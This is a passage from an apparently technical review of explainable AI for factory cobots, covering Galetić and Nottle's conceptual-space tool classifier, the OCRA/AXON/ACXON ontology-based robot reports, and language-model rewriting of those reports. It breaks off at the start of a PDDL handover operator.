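R = √( Σ (wᵢ / Σw) × μᵢ² )

To calculate R, the software squares each membership, multiplies the square by that property's share of the total weight, adds up the results and takes the square root. R is 1 if the object matches the concept perfectly on every property and 0 if it matches on none. The software calculates R for every concept and chooses the one with the highest value.

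This rule can classify a tool differently from the Voronoi tessellation, which Galetić and Nottle also say the system uses to learn its space. Suppose that drills in a workshop all weigh close to 1.6 kg, while riveters average 2.4 kg but vary widely. A 1.9 kg tool is closer to the drill prototype, but its weight may be more typical of a riveter. The 2022 paper does not explain how the two rules are related, and a certifier would need to know which one determines the classification.

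### The drill that is a riveter

Galetić and Nottle's main example is an object that resembles the drills the robot has seen but is for riveting. The following numbers, including two possible settings for the weights, are invented to show how the formula applies to such a case.

| Property | Membership in "drill" | Membership in "riveter" | Weight in setting A | Weight in setting B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
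| Size | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Shape | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Use | 0.05 | 0.95 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Resulting typicality R | | | drill 0.52, riveter 0.85 | drill 0.81, riveter 0.69 |

In setting A the weights add up to 6, so the calculation is

drill: √( 1/6 × 0.9² + 1/6 × 0.9² + 4/6 × 0.05² ) ≈ 0.52

riveter: √( 1/6 × 0.7² + 1/6 × 0.5² + 4/6 × 0.95² ) ≈ 0.85

The robot correctly calls the object a riveter. In setting B, which gives use half the weight of size or shape, it calls the same object a drill. The measurements and memberships are the same in both settings, so the difference comes from the weights alone. The answer changes when the weight for use falls below about 0.98. With all three weights equal to 1, the result is almost a tie, at 0.735 for "drill" and 0.740 for "riveter".

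The example also shows that this kind of model lets engineers calculate an input's influence exactly. In setting A, use contributes 83% of the sum under the square root for "riveter", whereas a method such as LIME would have to estimate that influence from outside the model. Engineers can also work out, as above, how far a weight would have to move before the answer changed. From the property values onward, the system therefore meets the condition that an agent should compute its decision from what it shows.

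The formula squares the memberships, so strong matches count for more than weak ones. The drill scores 0.52 in setting A, where an ordinary weighted average would give 0.33. No single mismatch can rule a concept out, so an object with exactly the size and shape of a drill would still have a typicality of 0.58 even if it could not drill at all. The system always chooses the concept with the highest score, even if the object is unlike any of its concepts. A factory would probably want the robot to ask for help when the highest score is below a set minimum.

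### What the user sees

The software can turn its result into a sentence. Galetić and Nottle suggest a short one that names the object as a drill and gives its size, shape and use as the reasons. They also propose a *radar chart*, in which each property has an axis running outwards from the centre and the object's memberships form a shape across the axes. They suggest that the more this shape overlaps with the prototype, the more typical the object is.

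That is not always true, because the formula uses weights and the area of the chart does not. In the invented example, the object's shape fills 30% of the area on the chart for "drill" and 50% on the chart for "riveter". A fitter who compared the two would conclude that the object is a riveter, but in setting B the robot has classified it as a drill. With four or more axes, the area also depends on their order. Memberships of 1, 1, 0 and 0 enclose an area if the two 1s are next to each other, but none if they are opposite. The chart is easy to read and every value on it comes from the model, but it can still give the wrong impression of why the robot decided as it did. A bar for each property's weighted contribution would avoid both problems.

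The sentence can mislead by omission. In setting B, the robot could truthfully report that the object has the right size and shape for a drill without mentioning that its use hardly matches. A fitter would learn more from a comparison, for example that the object looks more like a drill but people use it for riveting. The system already has the numbers for such a sentence because it scores every concept. Galetić and Nottle did not test whether either form helps a worker notice a mistake.

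### Where the weights come from

The weights can decide the answer, so they need a justification. Galetić and Nottle propose to derive them from psychological research, according to which a property matters more to a concept the less it varies among the concept's members. Colour, for example, should have a higher weight for oranges than for apples, because apples come in more colours. It should have a low weight for most tools, because manufacturers can paint them any colour.

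The 2022 paper describes the weights as learned in this way, but the caption to its main figure says that they are "currently arbitrated" and that the team will derive them from empirical hypotheses in future. So people chose the weights used in the demonstration. Work on typicality seldom discusses how to determine the prototypes and weights, as Richard-Bollans, Bennett and Cohn (2020) observe in *Automatic Generation of Typicality Measures for Spatial Language in Grounded Settings*.

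The proposed rule might not solve the problem in a factory, because it measures how much a property varies within one concept, while classification depends on differences between concepts. If every drill and every riveter in a workshop has a pistol grip, the grip hardly varies, so the rule would give it a high weight for both. A pistol grip would then raise both scores without helping to tell the tools apart. It would also take up part of the total weight, reducing the influence of use, which does distinguish them.

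The same weights may not work for both measuring typicality and choosing a category. People may rely on different features when they decide whether a word applies than when they judge how good an example is. Richard-Bollans, Gómez Álvarez and Cohn (2020) studied this difference in English spatial prepositions, such as "in" and "on", and hypothesised that an object's own properties and the actions it allows matter more when deciding whether the word applies. If the same is true of tools, use should weigh heavily when the robot decides that something is a drill, while size and shape may matter more to how typical a drill it is. A robot that always picks the category an object is most typical of could then make mistakes even if it measured typicality perfectly.

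Some categories depend on definitions that similarity cannot capture. Biologists classify a dolphin as a mammal even though it looks like a fish. Galetić and Nottle leave such constraints outside their model. Factories have many such categories. For example, a torque wrench with an expired calibration certificate may look and work exactly like an approved one, but a fitter must not use it. A cobot would need an explicit rule to exclude that wrench, in addition to the conceptual space.

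Hand-set weights can at least be inspected. A certifier who sees a weight of 4 for use can ask why, change it to 2 and see which objects the system then classifies differently. An ordinary neural network has no single such number to change. But the fitter would have to know about the weights to make the same check, and neither the sentence nor the radar chart shows them.

### How the agent knows what a tool is for

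ConceptNet's entries on the uses of tools are free text, so "drilling holes in things" and "drill a hole in something" are separate entries. Each has a score that reflects how reliable its source is. Galetić and Nottle group the entries with similar meanings and convert the scores into memberships with the *softmax* function:

membership of use k = e^(score of k) / sum of e^(score) over all uses

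For an object that someone uses to drill holes, this gives a membership of 0.9999997 in the use property of "drill". The paper describes this as a reasonable quantity, and it is reasonable to treat drilling as the normal use of a drill, but the seven decimal places come from the exponential function. With only one competing use, a difference of about 15 between the scores would produce this number. Dividing all the scores by ten would reduce the membership to about 0.82 without changing the entries or their relative reliability. The number therefore shouldn't be read as a probability, and certainly not as the probability that the robot has identified the object correctly.

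It also assumes that the robot already has information about what the object is for. ConceptNet lists uses under words, so a program needs the word "drill" to look up what a drill is for, but finding that word is the classifier's task. The simulation can avoid this problem because its developers can attach true values to objects, including their uses. But a robot that is given the information that an object is for riveting hardly needs the object's size and shape to classify it as a riveter.

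In a real factory, the information would have to come from elsewhere. Galetić and Nottle mention software that recognises tasks in video, so that a cobot could see someone drilling and infer that the object in their hand is a drill. This would work for a tool in use but not for one lying on a rack, where the cobot would usually have to find it. They also suggest inferring an object's use from its physical properties. For example, a large hand-held object with a flat steel tip is probably for hitting nails. This could work for a tool on a rack, but it would fail in the case the example is meant to solve, because if a riveter looks like a drill, a program that infers use from appearance is likely to infer drilling.

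ConceptNet also probably lacks entries for many of the highly specific, rarely photographed tools that Galetić and Nottle want to classify. Volunteers who record general knowledge are unlikely to have described a fixture that one factory made for one aircraft. As evidence of ConceptNet's quality, Galetić and Nottle cite that it helps word embeddings judge how related words are, which is a different task from listing the uses of specialised tools. A manufacturer would probably have to write its own entries, perhaps from tool catalogues and work instructions. A barcode or radio tag on each tool would be a simpler source for its name and use, but it would also remove much of the need for a classifier.

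### The assumption that properties are independent

The typicality formula treats each property as an axis at right angles to the rest. Galetić and Nottle acknowledge that this leaves out correlations between properties, which people learn easily. For example, the colour of a fruit is a clue to its taste and ripeness.

The system can therefore count the same evidence twice. In the invented example with equal weights, the object was narrowly classified as a riveter, scoring 0.740 for "riveter" and 0.735 for "drill". If an engineer adds mass as a fourth property, also with a weight of 1, it might have the same memberships as size, 0.9 for "drill" and 0.7 for "riveter", because larger tools tend to be heavier. The scores then become 0.78 for "drill" and 0.73 for "riveter", and the classification changes. Yet mass adds almost no new information, because the object's size already indicated roughly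 how heavy it was. An explanation that listed size and mass as separate reasons would make the evidence seem stronger than it is.

A related problem is the shape of the regions. When software adds up distances across domains, as Bechberger and Kühnberger's does, a convex region has to be a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. They illustrate the problem with the concepts "child" and "adult" and the domains of age and height. Children get taller as they get older, so a natural region for "child" would slope upwards, but the rectangle that contains all children also contains toddlers as tall as teenagers. Likewise, a rectangle for drills might include a drill as big as the largest and as light as the smallest, which could well be an empty casing.

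They solve this by relaxing the requirement of convexity. They build a concept from several overlapping boxes, which can follow a slope like a staircase, and require only that all the boxes share a central area. The resulting region is *star-shaped*, meaning that everything between a member and a point in the central area also belongs to the concept, but something between two outlying members may not. This represents the correlation but makes the concept somewhat less readable, because a person can describe one box by giving a range for each property but needs a longer description for a staircase of boxes. *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations* (2018) includes a tool for viewing such regions and demonstrates it on a space of fruits whose three dimensions are hue, roundness and sweetness. Nobody can draw a ten-dimensional space this way, so engineers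 would have to examine it a few dimensions at a time and might miss correlations among the others.

Galetić and Nottle knew of Bechberger and Kühnberger's earlier formalisation but considered their own simpler model adequate for their case. It may be adequate for a handful of very different tools, but the correlations are likely to matter more as the tools become more similar and the system measures more properties.

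### Evidence from the Airbus papers

The 2022 paper shows that the parts of the system work together, from the simulated camera to the typicality scores. Its main figure gives results for two example objects, each compared with four concepts. The paper reports no accuracy over a larger set of objects, no comparison with an image classifier, and no test with workers. The simulator provided the imagery and true property values, and Galetić and Nottle left detecting objects and properties in a real factory to other research. The demonstration therefore cannot show how often grounding errors would cause a wrong classification.

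The paper reports "qualitative validation" from owners of Airbus's technical roadmaps, who have strategic oversight of AI and robotics. They confirmed that the approach was compatible with a vision of the company's future factories. This is evidence of the company's interest, but these managers were judging whether the project fitted its strategy and did not try to catch the robot's mistakes while assembling a wing. The paper explains that the team used a simulation because the existing industrial set-up did not readily allow cobots on the factory floor.

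The claim that the method needs little data is plausible but untested. A new concept may need only a few labelled examples if the system can already measure the relevant properties. But some of the detectors need a lot of data themselves. A concept activation vector, for example, needs a neural network already trained on many images. Engineers can also adapt such a network to a new class of object with relatively few photographs, so an adapted network would be the natural comparison. A useful test would give both systems the same five or ten photographs of each tool and measure their accuracy on new photographs, with and without information about how the tools are used.

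Two later publications develop the work. In *Flexible and Inherently Comprehensible Knowledge Representation for Data-Efficient Learning*, Galetić and Nottle (2023) apply the same kind of model to manufacturing and relate it to an existing framework of what explanations should achieve. They argue that the model suits the different people who design, validate and operate the system. The abstract gives no accuracy figure and mentions no trial with workers.

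Galetić, Dylan Sheldon and Nottle presented a further paper at a 2024 conference on conceptual knowledge structures. According to the abstract in Cabrera, Ferré and colleagues' *Book of abstracts of CONCEPTS 2024*, the work combines property detectors from publicly available software with crowdsourced knowledge graphs and applies the typicality model to manufacturing artefacts. Its stated aims are to make the agent's knowledge comprehensible and to let it learn from little data, but this abstract too gives no measured result. The three papers show a continuing research programme. What can be read from them supports the feasibility of the design, but not any effect on workers' trust.

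### Learning the dimensions

In the Airbus system, people choose which properties to measure. This becomes laborious when a factory has thousands of kinds of parts. It would help if software could learn the dimensions, but it is difficult to keep learned dimensions readable.

A traditional method starts from people's judgements of similarity. Psychologists ask volunteers how alike two items are, for many pairs, and an algorithm places the items on a map so that the distances match the answers as well as possible. This takes a lot of work, since 20 tools form 190 pairs and 200 tools form 19,900. The axes of the map also have no names. With straight-line distance, an analyst can rotate the map without changing the distances, so the data alone do not determine which direction represents size, or whether any does. In *Cheaper Spaces*, Moullec and Douven describe the dimensions of such spaces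 as aiming to represent measurable properties, but researchers have to establish for each space whether they do.

Galetić and Nottle also suggest autoencoders. An *autoencoder* is a neural network that compresses its input, such as an image, into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the input from that list. The numbers may contain all the information the agent needs, but ordinary training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so a single number can mix length, colour and lighting. If an engineer looks at some examples and names one of the numbers "length", that name is a guess about what the network has learned, much like a post-hoc explanation. The engineer can check the name by increasing that number and looking at the reconstructed image. If the tool gets longer and also turns red, the name is at best incomplete.

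Language models offer a way to start from the names. *Probing the Conceptual Space of ChatGPT and GPT-4* (Chatterjee and Schockaert, 2023) explores whether such models can help to build conceptual spaces that allow comparisons by size, colour or shape. An engineer could, for instance, ask a model which of two tools is heavier, repeat the question for many pairs and use the answers to place the tools along a dimension called "weight". The dimension would have a readable name from the start, and nobody would have to photograph the tools.

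The values might still be wrong. Chatterjee and Schockaert point out that people rarely write about features such as shape, which makes them hard to learn from text. A specialised tool may hardly appear in the text. The model may also have learned something other than what the dimension's name suggests. If it ranks a "heavy-duty" stapler above an ordinary hammer for weight, it may be responding to how people describe the stapler and not to its mass. An engineer can find such errors in weight by weighing a sample of the tools. A dimension such as "suitable for delicate work" can't be measured so directly, and the best available check may be to ask several experienced fitters to rank the tools and see how far they agree with the model and with one another.

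## Laboratory demonstrations: a robot that reports its collaboration from an ontology

A cobot has to keep track of what it and its human partner are doing, and a worker or an accident investigator may later want a record of it. Alberto Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues at a robotics institute in Barcelona have built robots that store this knowledge in an ontology and generate written reports from it. A report might state that a person stopped taking part in a shared task, or that one run of a task took longer than another. The team has tested these reports in the laboratory, mostly by measuring the texts and once with a small group of readers.

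### What an ontology adds to a list of facts

Engineers often write ontologies for robots in a *description logic*, a formal language for defining classes and the relations between them. Ellis, Severyn and colleagues (2025), in *OntoPret*, use one to define how a machine should interpret the behaviour of the people who work with it. Two of their statements are

Actor ⊑ ∃performsRole.Role

Task-Oriented ⊑ ¬Deviation

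The sign ⊑ means that everything in the class on the left is also in the class on the right, ∃ means "at least one", and ¬ means "not". So every actor performs at least one role, and no behaviour is both task-oriented and a deviation from the task. Experiments are needed to determine how well people read such notation.

A reasoning program can use such statements to infer new facts and detect contradictions. Given that a fitter is an actor, it infers that he performs some role. If he walks away from the assembly line and the software labels this both task-oriented and a deviation, a *consistency check* detects that at least one label is wrong, but an engineer still has to find out which.

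A definition is stronger than either statement because it works in both directions. Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues (2025), in *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans*, define the cost of a plan as follows:

PlanCost(q) ≡ Quality(q) ∧ ∃p (Plan(p) ∧ hasCost(p, q))

In words, q is a plan cost if and only if q is a quality and some plan p has q as its cost. The program can therefore infer that a plan with this cost exists when it is given that q is a plan cost, and it can classify q as a plan cost when it is given that a plan has the quality q as its cost.

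These ontologies make the open-world assumption, so an unstated fact is treated as unknown, not false. If nobody had entered the fitter's role, a conventional database might report an error, but here the program infers that he has a role that nobody has recorded. This assumption suits a robot that sees only part of its surroundings, but it makes reporting that something did not happen harder. If a person leaves a shared task and the robot just stops recording their participation, the program can't infer that they left. Version 2 of the Web Ontology Language (OWL) therefore lets engineers store explicit negative statements, such as that the person is not a participant in event 15. Somebody has to decide, or write software that decides, when the robot has enough evidence to store one.

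The Barcelona robots use OWL 2 DL, a version of the OWL ontology language that limits what engineers can express so that a reasoning program can always finish its work. It can't express, for example, that a cost of 5 is better than a cost of 10. The team makes such comparisons with separate rules in Prolog, a logic programming language, so a certifier would have to read these rules as well as the ontology.

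### Standards, KnowRob and a robot's memory

Two robots can exchange knowledge only if their vocabularies agree. The engineering association IEEE published a standard with a core ontology for robotics and automation in 2015, and another for autonomous robots in 2021. In the article that introduced their ontology, OCRA, Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues (2022) note that ontologies have spread in industry partly because engineers can build them in modules and reuse them.

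The team also built on KnowRob, a knowledge base for robots that dates from 2009. Its second generation, which Michael Beetz and colleagues presented in 2018, includes an *episodic memory*. The psychologist Endel Tulving introduced this term in 1972 for a person's memory of experiences at particular times and places. KnowRob's version keeps two linked records of each episode. One contains sensor data, such as camera images, forces and the positions of objects. The other is a symbolic log of the tasks, their goals and their observed effects. The written reports draw on this log.

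Ellis and colleagues say that KnowRob represents robotic tasks in detail but does not integrate human collaborators effectively. OCRA adds some of the missing vocabulary. Both use the same general ontology for basic classes such as events, agents and plans. *Robot explanatory narratives of collaborative and adaptive experiences* (Olivares-Alarcos, Andriella and colleagues, 2023) reports combining the two without contradiction.

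### Collaboration and plan adaptation in OCRA

OCRA (ontology for collaborative robotics and adaptation) has two main concepts. A *collaboration* is an event in which at least two agents share a goal and a plan for achieving it, and interact while they carry out the plan. A *plan adaptation* is an event in which an agent carrying out a plan assesses the current or expected situation and changes to a new plan so that it can keep pursuing the same goal.

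Each definition determines what the robot has to record. To report a collaboration, it needs the shared goal, the shared plan and the agents executing it. To report an adaptation, it needs the old plan, the new plan, the situation that caused the change and the agent that made it. If one of these is missing from memory, the report will have a gap in a predictable place, which is useful to an investigator.

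OCRA defines collaboration more narrowly than everyday usage does. If a fitter and a cobot fill the same tray but follow different plans, OCRA doesn't count this as collaboration, although the fitter would probably say they were working together. The definition also requires facts that are hard to obtain. A camera can't show what plan a person has in mind, so the robot has to infer it from their behaviour or get it from someone. This is a grounding problem like those of the tool classifier, except that the symbol refers to an intention instead of a visible object.

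According to its abstract, *OCRA* (2022) tests the ontology on a task in which a person and a robot fill a tray. It shows that a robot could use the ontology to answer a set of *competency questions*, those an ontology must be able to answer, and it studies cases in which the descriptions of events were incomplete or contradictory.

*Knowledge Representation for Explainability in Collaborative Robotics and Adaptation* (2021), an earlier workshop paper by Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and Alenyà, gives an example of such a question. A robot arm is about to place a token in compartment 9 of the tray when it detects a high risk of colliding with the person. It stops and lets the person push it freely until they tell it to resume. If the person asks why it stopped, the software can answer at three levels of abstraction. It can list the stored triples, which helps a developer find errors, or join them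 into sentences. For the most abstract answer, it fills in OCRA's written definition of a plan adaptation, with "collision risk is high" as the situation and "stop and remain compliant until human command" as the new plan.

The filled-in definition is the easiest of the three for a worker to follow because it connects the change of plan with its cause. However, its wording comes from OCRA's text for human readers, which, as in any ontology, can stop matching the axioms the program reasons from. The 2021 software also started from triples the researchers supplied, so it did not yet search the robot's memory.

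### How AXON turns stored facts into sentences

AXON, the algorithm in the 2023 paper, does search the memory. It works on triples with two times added, to show when each fact held, and a sign to show whether the statement is positive or negative. The user chooses a type of event, a period of time and a level of detail:

- Level 1 gives only the event's class, for example that it was a collaboration.
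- Level 2 adds the facts that link the event directly to something else, such as its plan and participants.
- Level 3 adds facts about those things, for example the goal of the plan, provided that they held during the event.

Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues illustrate the method with five facts about an event in the tray task.

| Subject | Property | Object | Time | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | has plan | Place Tokens By Color | 200–240 | positive |
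| Event 27 | has participant | Robot | 200–240 | positive |
| Place Tokens By Color | is plan of | Human | 200–240 | negative |
| Human | is participant in | Event 27 | 200–240 | positive |
| Human | is a type of | Physical Agent | 1–1000 | positive |

In plain words, a robot and a person took part in the event, but only the robot was following the plan to place the tokens by colour. AXON turns the facts into text in four steps, which follow rules that people commonly use when they combine statements:

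1. *Casting* gives the facts a uniform direction. "Human is participant in Event 27" becomes "Event 27 has participant Human", so that the event is the subject. The negative fact about the plan becomes "Human has plan Place Tokens By Color", still marked as negative.
2. *Clustering* puts together all the facts with the same subject.
3. *Ordering* places the event first, followed by the other subjects, starting with the one that has the most facts. Within each cluster, the subject's class comes first.
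4. *Grouping* merges facts that differ only in their object, then joins the rest into sentences with words such as "and", "from" and "to".

The resulting text begins "'Event 27' has participant 'Robot and Human' from 200.0 to 240.0." In a later sentence, the human "(not) has plan" to place the tokens by colour. The wording is stilted because AXON keeps the names of classes and properties almost unchanged, but this also lets a developer easily check the text by tracing each phrase to a stored fact. The four steps rearrange the facts without adding any, so the text is faithful to the robot's memory.

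The text is less informative about the reasoning. In event 15, the person takes off the tracker the robot uses to locate their hand, then walks away while the robot continues alone. At level 1, the text states that the event was not a collaboration but gives no reason. At level 3, it also states that the person and the robot had the same goal, that the plan belonged to both, and that the person was not a participant. Only the last fact explains why the event was not a collaboration, but the text doesn't identify it as the reason. A reader who knows OCRA's definition of collaboration can work out which condition failed, but a new operator would have to guess.

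### Twelve events and thirty readers

The team ran the tray task twelve times to produce different situations. Three runs were collaborations, and in six the robot adapted its plan, for example by going to another compartment when the person filled the one it was heading for. In the other three, a requirement for collaboration was not met, for instance because the person left.

The researchers recorded these runs on video and then entered the facts by hand to make sure that the knowledge base was accurate. The texts therefore describe what the researchers saw. The demonstration shows that AXON can generate text from an accurate knowledge base, but not that the robot would have noticed from its own sensors that the person had left, or could have known which plan the person was following.

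Thirty people took part in a pilot study. They were between 21 and 59 years old, with an average age of 29, and 28 of them had a background in engineering, artificial intelligence or robotics. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues asked them to imagine they were training to work with the robot. Each participant watched a video of the twelve events, with a text from AXON after each event. Ten people saw the texts at level 1, ten at level 2 and ten at level 3. All participants then rated the information from 0 to 10 for its amount, relevance, understandability, interpretability and objectivity, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a usefulness score.

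All three levels scored above 6.5. Level 2 scored highest overall, mainly for its amount of information and its interpretability, while participants rated level 3 as more understandable. In answers to open questions, 20 of the 30 participants found the texts greatly helpful as preparation for working with the robot, including five at level 1, seven at level 2 and eight at level 3. The difference between five and eight out of ten could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.35). Half of all participants would have preferred a summary to a complete but repetitive text, as would seven of the ten who had read the long level 3 texts.

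The study measured participants' opinions of the texts, not what they learned from them. Nobody had to predict the robot's next action, find an error in a text or work with the robot afterwards. Twenty-six participants thought that the video alone would not have prepared them, but no group watched it without the texts, so the study did not test this. Engineers and roboticists may also tolerate phrases like "(not) has plan" better than most operators would.

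### Reporting only the differences between two plans

A worker often wants to know why the robot did one thing and not another. In an influential review of research on explanation, Tim Miller argued that people usually ask for this kind of contrast and expect only a selection of the reasons. AXON can only describe each plan separately, which leaves the reader to compare them. Its successor, ACXON, which Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues published in *Information Sciences* in 2026, compares the plans for the reader.

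The robot first has to decide which plan is better. OCRA could express that one plan was better than another but gave no method for determining this. The new version compares plans by cost, expected duration and number of tasks, and lower is better for each. In the team's example, someone asks a robot for a drink without specifying which. Bringing tea would take 6 tasks and 27 seconds, with a cost of 27, while bringing cola would take 8 tasks and 59 seconds, with a cost of 59. Tea is better on all three measures, so it is the better plan under the rules.

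The rules don't rank two plans if one is cheaper and the other is faster. Read literally, they also don't rank plans that tie on one measure, because a plan has to be better on every one. The robot must then choose in some other way, and the stored comparison won't contain the reason for its choice. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues offer the rules as an illustration and suggest that users could give the measures different weights. Those weights would have to be justified, as with the typicality formula. The measures can also overlap. In the example, the cost and the duration are the same number, so "cheaper" and "faster" are one reason.

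Once the robot has compared the plans, ACXON collects the facts about both and removes the ones they share. For example, if both plans contain the same task at the same time, the program deletes that fact and any further facts about the task from both descriptions. It then applies its own version of AXON's four steps and joins contrasting facts with "while". Part of the result reads "'cola cost' has value '59', while 'tea cost' has value '27'."

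Leaving out shared facts makes sense when explaining why the robot prefers tea, but it would be a mistake if the worker wanted to know whether either plan was acceptable. If both plans took a cobot through an area where people were working, ACXON would omit this from the comparison, and the worker might approve the better of two unsafe plans.

The team compared ACXON with AXON on 30 pairs of plans from three planning competition problems, applying AXON to each plan separately. At level 3, ACXON reduced the average number of facts from 306 to 91, and the estimated time to listen to the text fell from 13 minutes to a little over 4. At level 2, the listening time fell from 171 to 101 seconds. At level 1, it rose from 5 to 9 seconds because ACXON's text includes how the plans compare, whereas AXON's only identifies both as plans.

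The researchers calculated the times from word counts, assuming 160 words per minute for speech; no one read or listened to the texts. They also used the Dale–Chall formula, which estimates how much schooling a reader needs, based on sentence length and the share of unfamiliar words. At level 3 the estimate rose from 2.8 to 7.9, so the shorter text was harder to read by this measure, because contrasts require longer sentences. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues accept that even 4 minutes is too long for a conversation with a robot. They propose giving the level 1 text first and adding detail on request, or restricting the comparison to measures such as cost. In the drinks example, this restriction cuts the retrieved facts from 15 to 7.

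### What counts as a typical run

*Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) applies ACXON to a task closer to factory work. In a laboratory version of an industrial inspection, a person and a robot arm check the metal cases of solid-state drives for damage. The arm moves a camera over a tray of twelve cases, and a learned model classifies each one as damaged or not. If the model's confidence is below a threshold, the robot leaves the case for the person to check.

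The researchers recorded 18 runs with one person, varying the threshold and the order in which the person worked. This time they calculated the facts from the robot's recorded data. Each run has a duration, a number of inspections and a "cost", defined as the number of times the robot was unsure. These measures overlap too, because the person inspects doubtful cases again, so more doubts generally mean more inspections.

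The robot also classifies each value as typical or atypical, using the shortest interval that contains a set share of past values. Statisticians call this a *highest density interval*. For n runs and a share α, the interval must contain at least

k = ⌈α × n⌉

values, where the brackets mean rounding up. The program sorts the values, looks at every group of k neighbours and chooses the group with the smallest difference between its lowest and highest value. The team set α to 0.68, because about 68% of values in a normal distribution lie within one standard deviation of the mean.

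Suppose that six runs took 24, 31, 32, 33, 35 and 41 minutes (these durations are invented). Then k = ⌈0.68 × 6⌉ = ⌈4.08⌉ = 5, so there are two groups to compare:

- 24 to 35 minutes, a difference of 11
- 31 to 41 minutes, a difference of 10

The interval from 31 to 41 minutes is shorter, so those five runs are typical and the 24-minute run is atypical. The atypical run here is the fastest, so the label doesn't mean that anything went wrong.

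The labels can change as the robot gains experience. If a seventh run takes 25 minutes, k is still 5, but the shortest interval is now 24 to 33 minutes. The 24-minute run becomes typical, and the runs of 35 and 41 minutes become atypical. With so few runs, one more can change several labels, and a worker who remembers yesterday's report could reasonably think the robot had made a mistake.

A rule then classifies a whole run as typical only if its duration, number of inspections and cost are all typical. With 18 runs, at least 13 must be typical on each measure. But if a different five runs were atypical on each measure, only 3 of the 18 would be typical overall. The measures overlap, so such an extreme result is unlikely, but the runs classified as typical could still be a minority.

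The rule is written in Prolog, which, unlike the ontology, ordinarily treats a statement it can't prove as false. If a run's duration were missing, a rule that checked only the stored values could label the run typical from the other two. The labels also depend on which runs are in memory. Here they reflect one person's way of working and a threshold the researchers varied on purpose, so a plant manager couldn't use them to judge what to expect from an ordinary shift.

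### Rewriting the report with a language model

The 18 runs form 153 pairs. For each pair, ACXON produced a text at each level of detail comparing the two runs. The researchers then gave the texts to gpt-oss:20b, a language model from OpenAI that runs on a single graphics card, and prompted it to make each one shorter and simpler while keeping its meaning.

In the team's example, ACXON's text contains "'Plan X makespan' has value '28.20'", where "makespan" means duration. In the rewritten version, plan X takes 28.20 time units, has 12 tasks and costs 0. The averages for all 153 pairs were as follows:

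| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words before rewriting | 28 | 742 | 1,789 |
| Words after rewriting | 19 | 105 | 132 |
| Reading ease before | 87.0 | 67.6 | 48.2 |
| Reading ease after | 86.3 | 80.7 | 84.6 |
| Similarity between the two texts | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

Reading ease is the Flesch score, which is higher for texts with shorter words and sentences. Rewriting made the texts much shorter at levels 2 and 3. At 150 words per minute, a person could listen to an average level 3 text in under a minute instead of 12. At level 1, rewriting cut nine words and did not significantly change reading ease.

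A few results had an unexpected format, and one was very poor. For one pair at level 3, the model turned a 4,876-word text into a 941-word list with a reading ease of −147, far worse than the original's −18. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues advise users of the method to inspect the explanations and adjust the prompt.

The model could also shorten its answers on request. Their average length fell from 110 to 63 words at level 2 and from 121 to 61 at level 3. At level 3, their similarity to ACXON's text also fell, from 0.79 to 0.71.

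None of these tests involved human readers. *Blending Ontologies and Language Models to Generate Sound and Natural Robot Explanations* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026), a short conference version, leaves the effects on trust and collaboration to future experiments. The texts are shorter and score better on a formula, which makes it more likely that a busy worker could use them, but the tests don't show whether a worker would understand them correctly.

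### Whether rewriting weakens faithfulness

AXON and ACXON assemble their texts from stored facts and a few connecting words. A language model generates new text, so it can omit, change or add facts. In the example above, ACXON's text gives the duration as a number without a unit, and the model added "time units". This is harmless, but adding "minutes" would have sounded just as natural and could have been wrong.

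The team's evidence that the rewriting preserves meaning is the similarity score. To calculate it, a program counts how often each word occurs in the two texts, ignoring very common words, and computes

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / ( √Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ² )

Here aᵢ is the number of times word i occurs in the original and bᵢ the number of times it occurs in the rewritten text. The score is 1 if the words occur in the same proportions and 0 if the texts have no counted words in common. It ignores word order, so "plan X is cheaper than plan Y" and "plan Y is cheaper than plan X" have a similarity of 1, though they contradict each other. But a correct paraphrase that replaces "is cheaper" with "costs less" gets a lower score. An average of 0.79 means that the model kept much of the vocabulary, but it doesn't measure how many of the statements are true.

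Even if every statement in a summary is true, the summary can leave out something important. At level 3 the model reduces about 1,800 words to about 130, and its prompt does not specify what the reader needs to know. If the one important difference between two runs is that the robot was uncertain about a case with a deep scratch, the summary could omit it. By contrast, when an engineer restricts ACXON to certain measures, the selection follows a rule that a certifier can read.

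The model may also produce a different text each time. The reported average lengths at levels 2 and 3 are 105 and 132 words in one set of results and 110 and 121 in another, apparently from separate runs on the same 153 pairs. A manufacturer would therefore have to save each explanation as the worker saw it.

These risks are still smaller than when a language model has to guess at a robot's reasons, because the original text remains available for comparison. A program could extract each number and comparison from the rewritten version, look them up in the knowledge base and reject the text if any didn't match. The published system doesn't include such a check. For short reports, a manufacturer could avoid the problem by using a fixed template, such as "Run X was faster than run Y by 12 minutes", instead of a language model, since level 1 texts are about as easy to read without rewriting.

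A faithful rewrite can still mislead if the stored terms are unclear. In the team's example, plan X "costs 0", which means that the robot was never unsure, but a worker would probably think it refers to money. The language model can't correct this if the text it receives doesn't explain the term. Replacing "cost" with "number of cases the robot was unsure about" in the original text would help more than simplifying the grammar.

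The reports also cover only part of what the robot does. They describe how two inspections differed in time, number of tasks and doubts, but not why the robot judged a particular case to be undamaged. That judgement comes from the learned model, whose reasoning the ontology doesn't represent. A behaviour tree, a structure of conditions and actions, controls the order of the robot's work. The knowledge base stores facts about these processes after the run, so its contents can be readable and correct even if the robot didn't use them to make its decisions.

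## Demonstrations with task plans: planning languages and behaviour trees

Engineers can also make a robot's control program readable. They can give the robot a plan, which lists the actions that lead to a goal, or a behaviour tree, which determines the next action from moment to moment. A worker could in principle read either before the robot moves.

### A handover in a planning language

The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) is the standard notation for planning problems. In PDDL an *operator* describes one type of action. It lists the action's *preconditions*, which are facts that must hold before the agent can act, and its *effects*, which are the facts that change. An operator for handing a torque driver to a worker could look like this:

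```
(:action hand-over-torque-driver
  :parameters (?w - worker)
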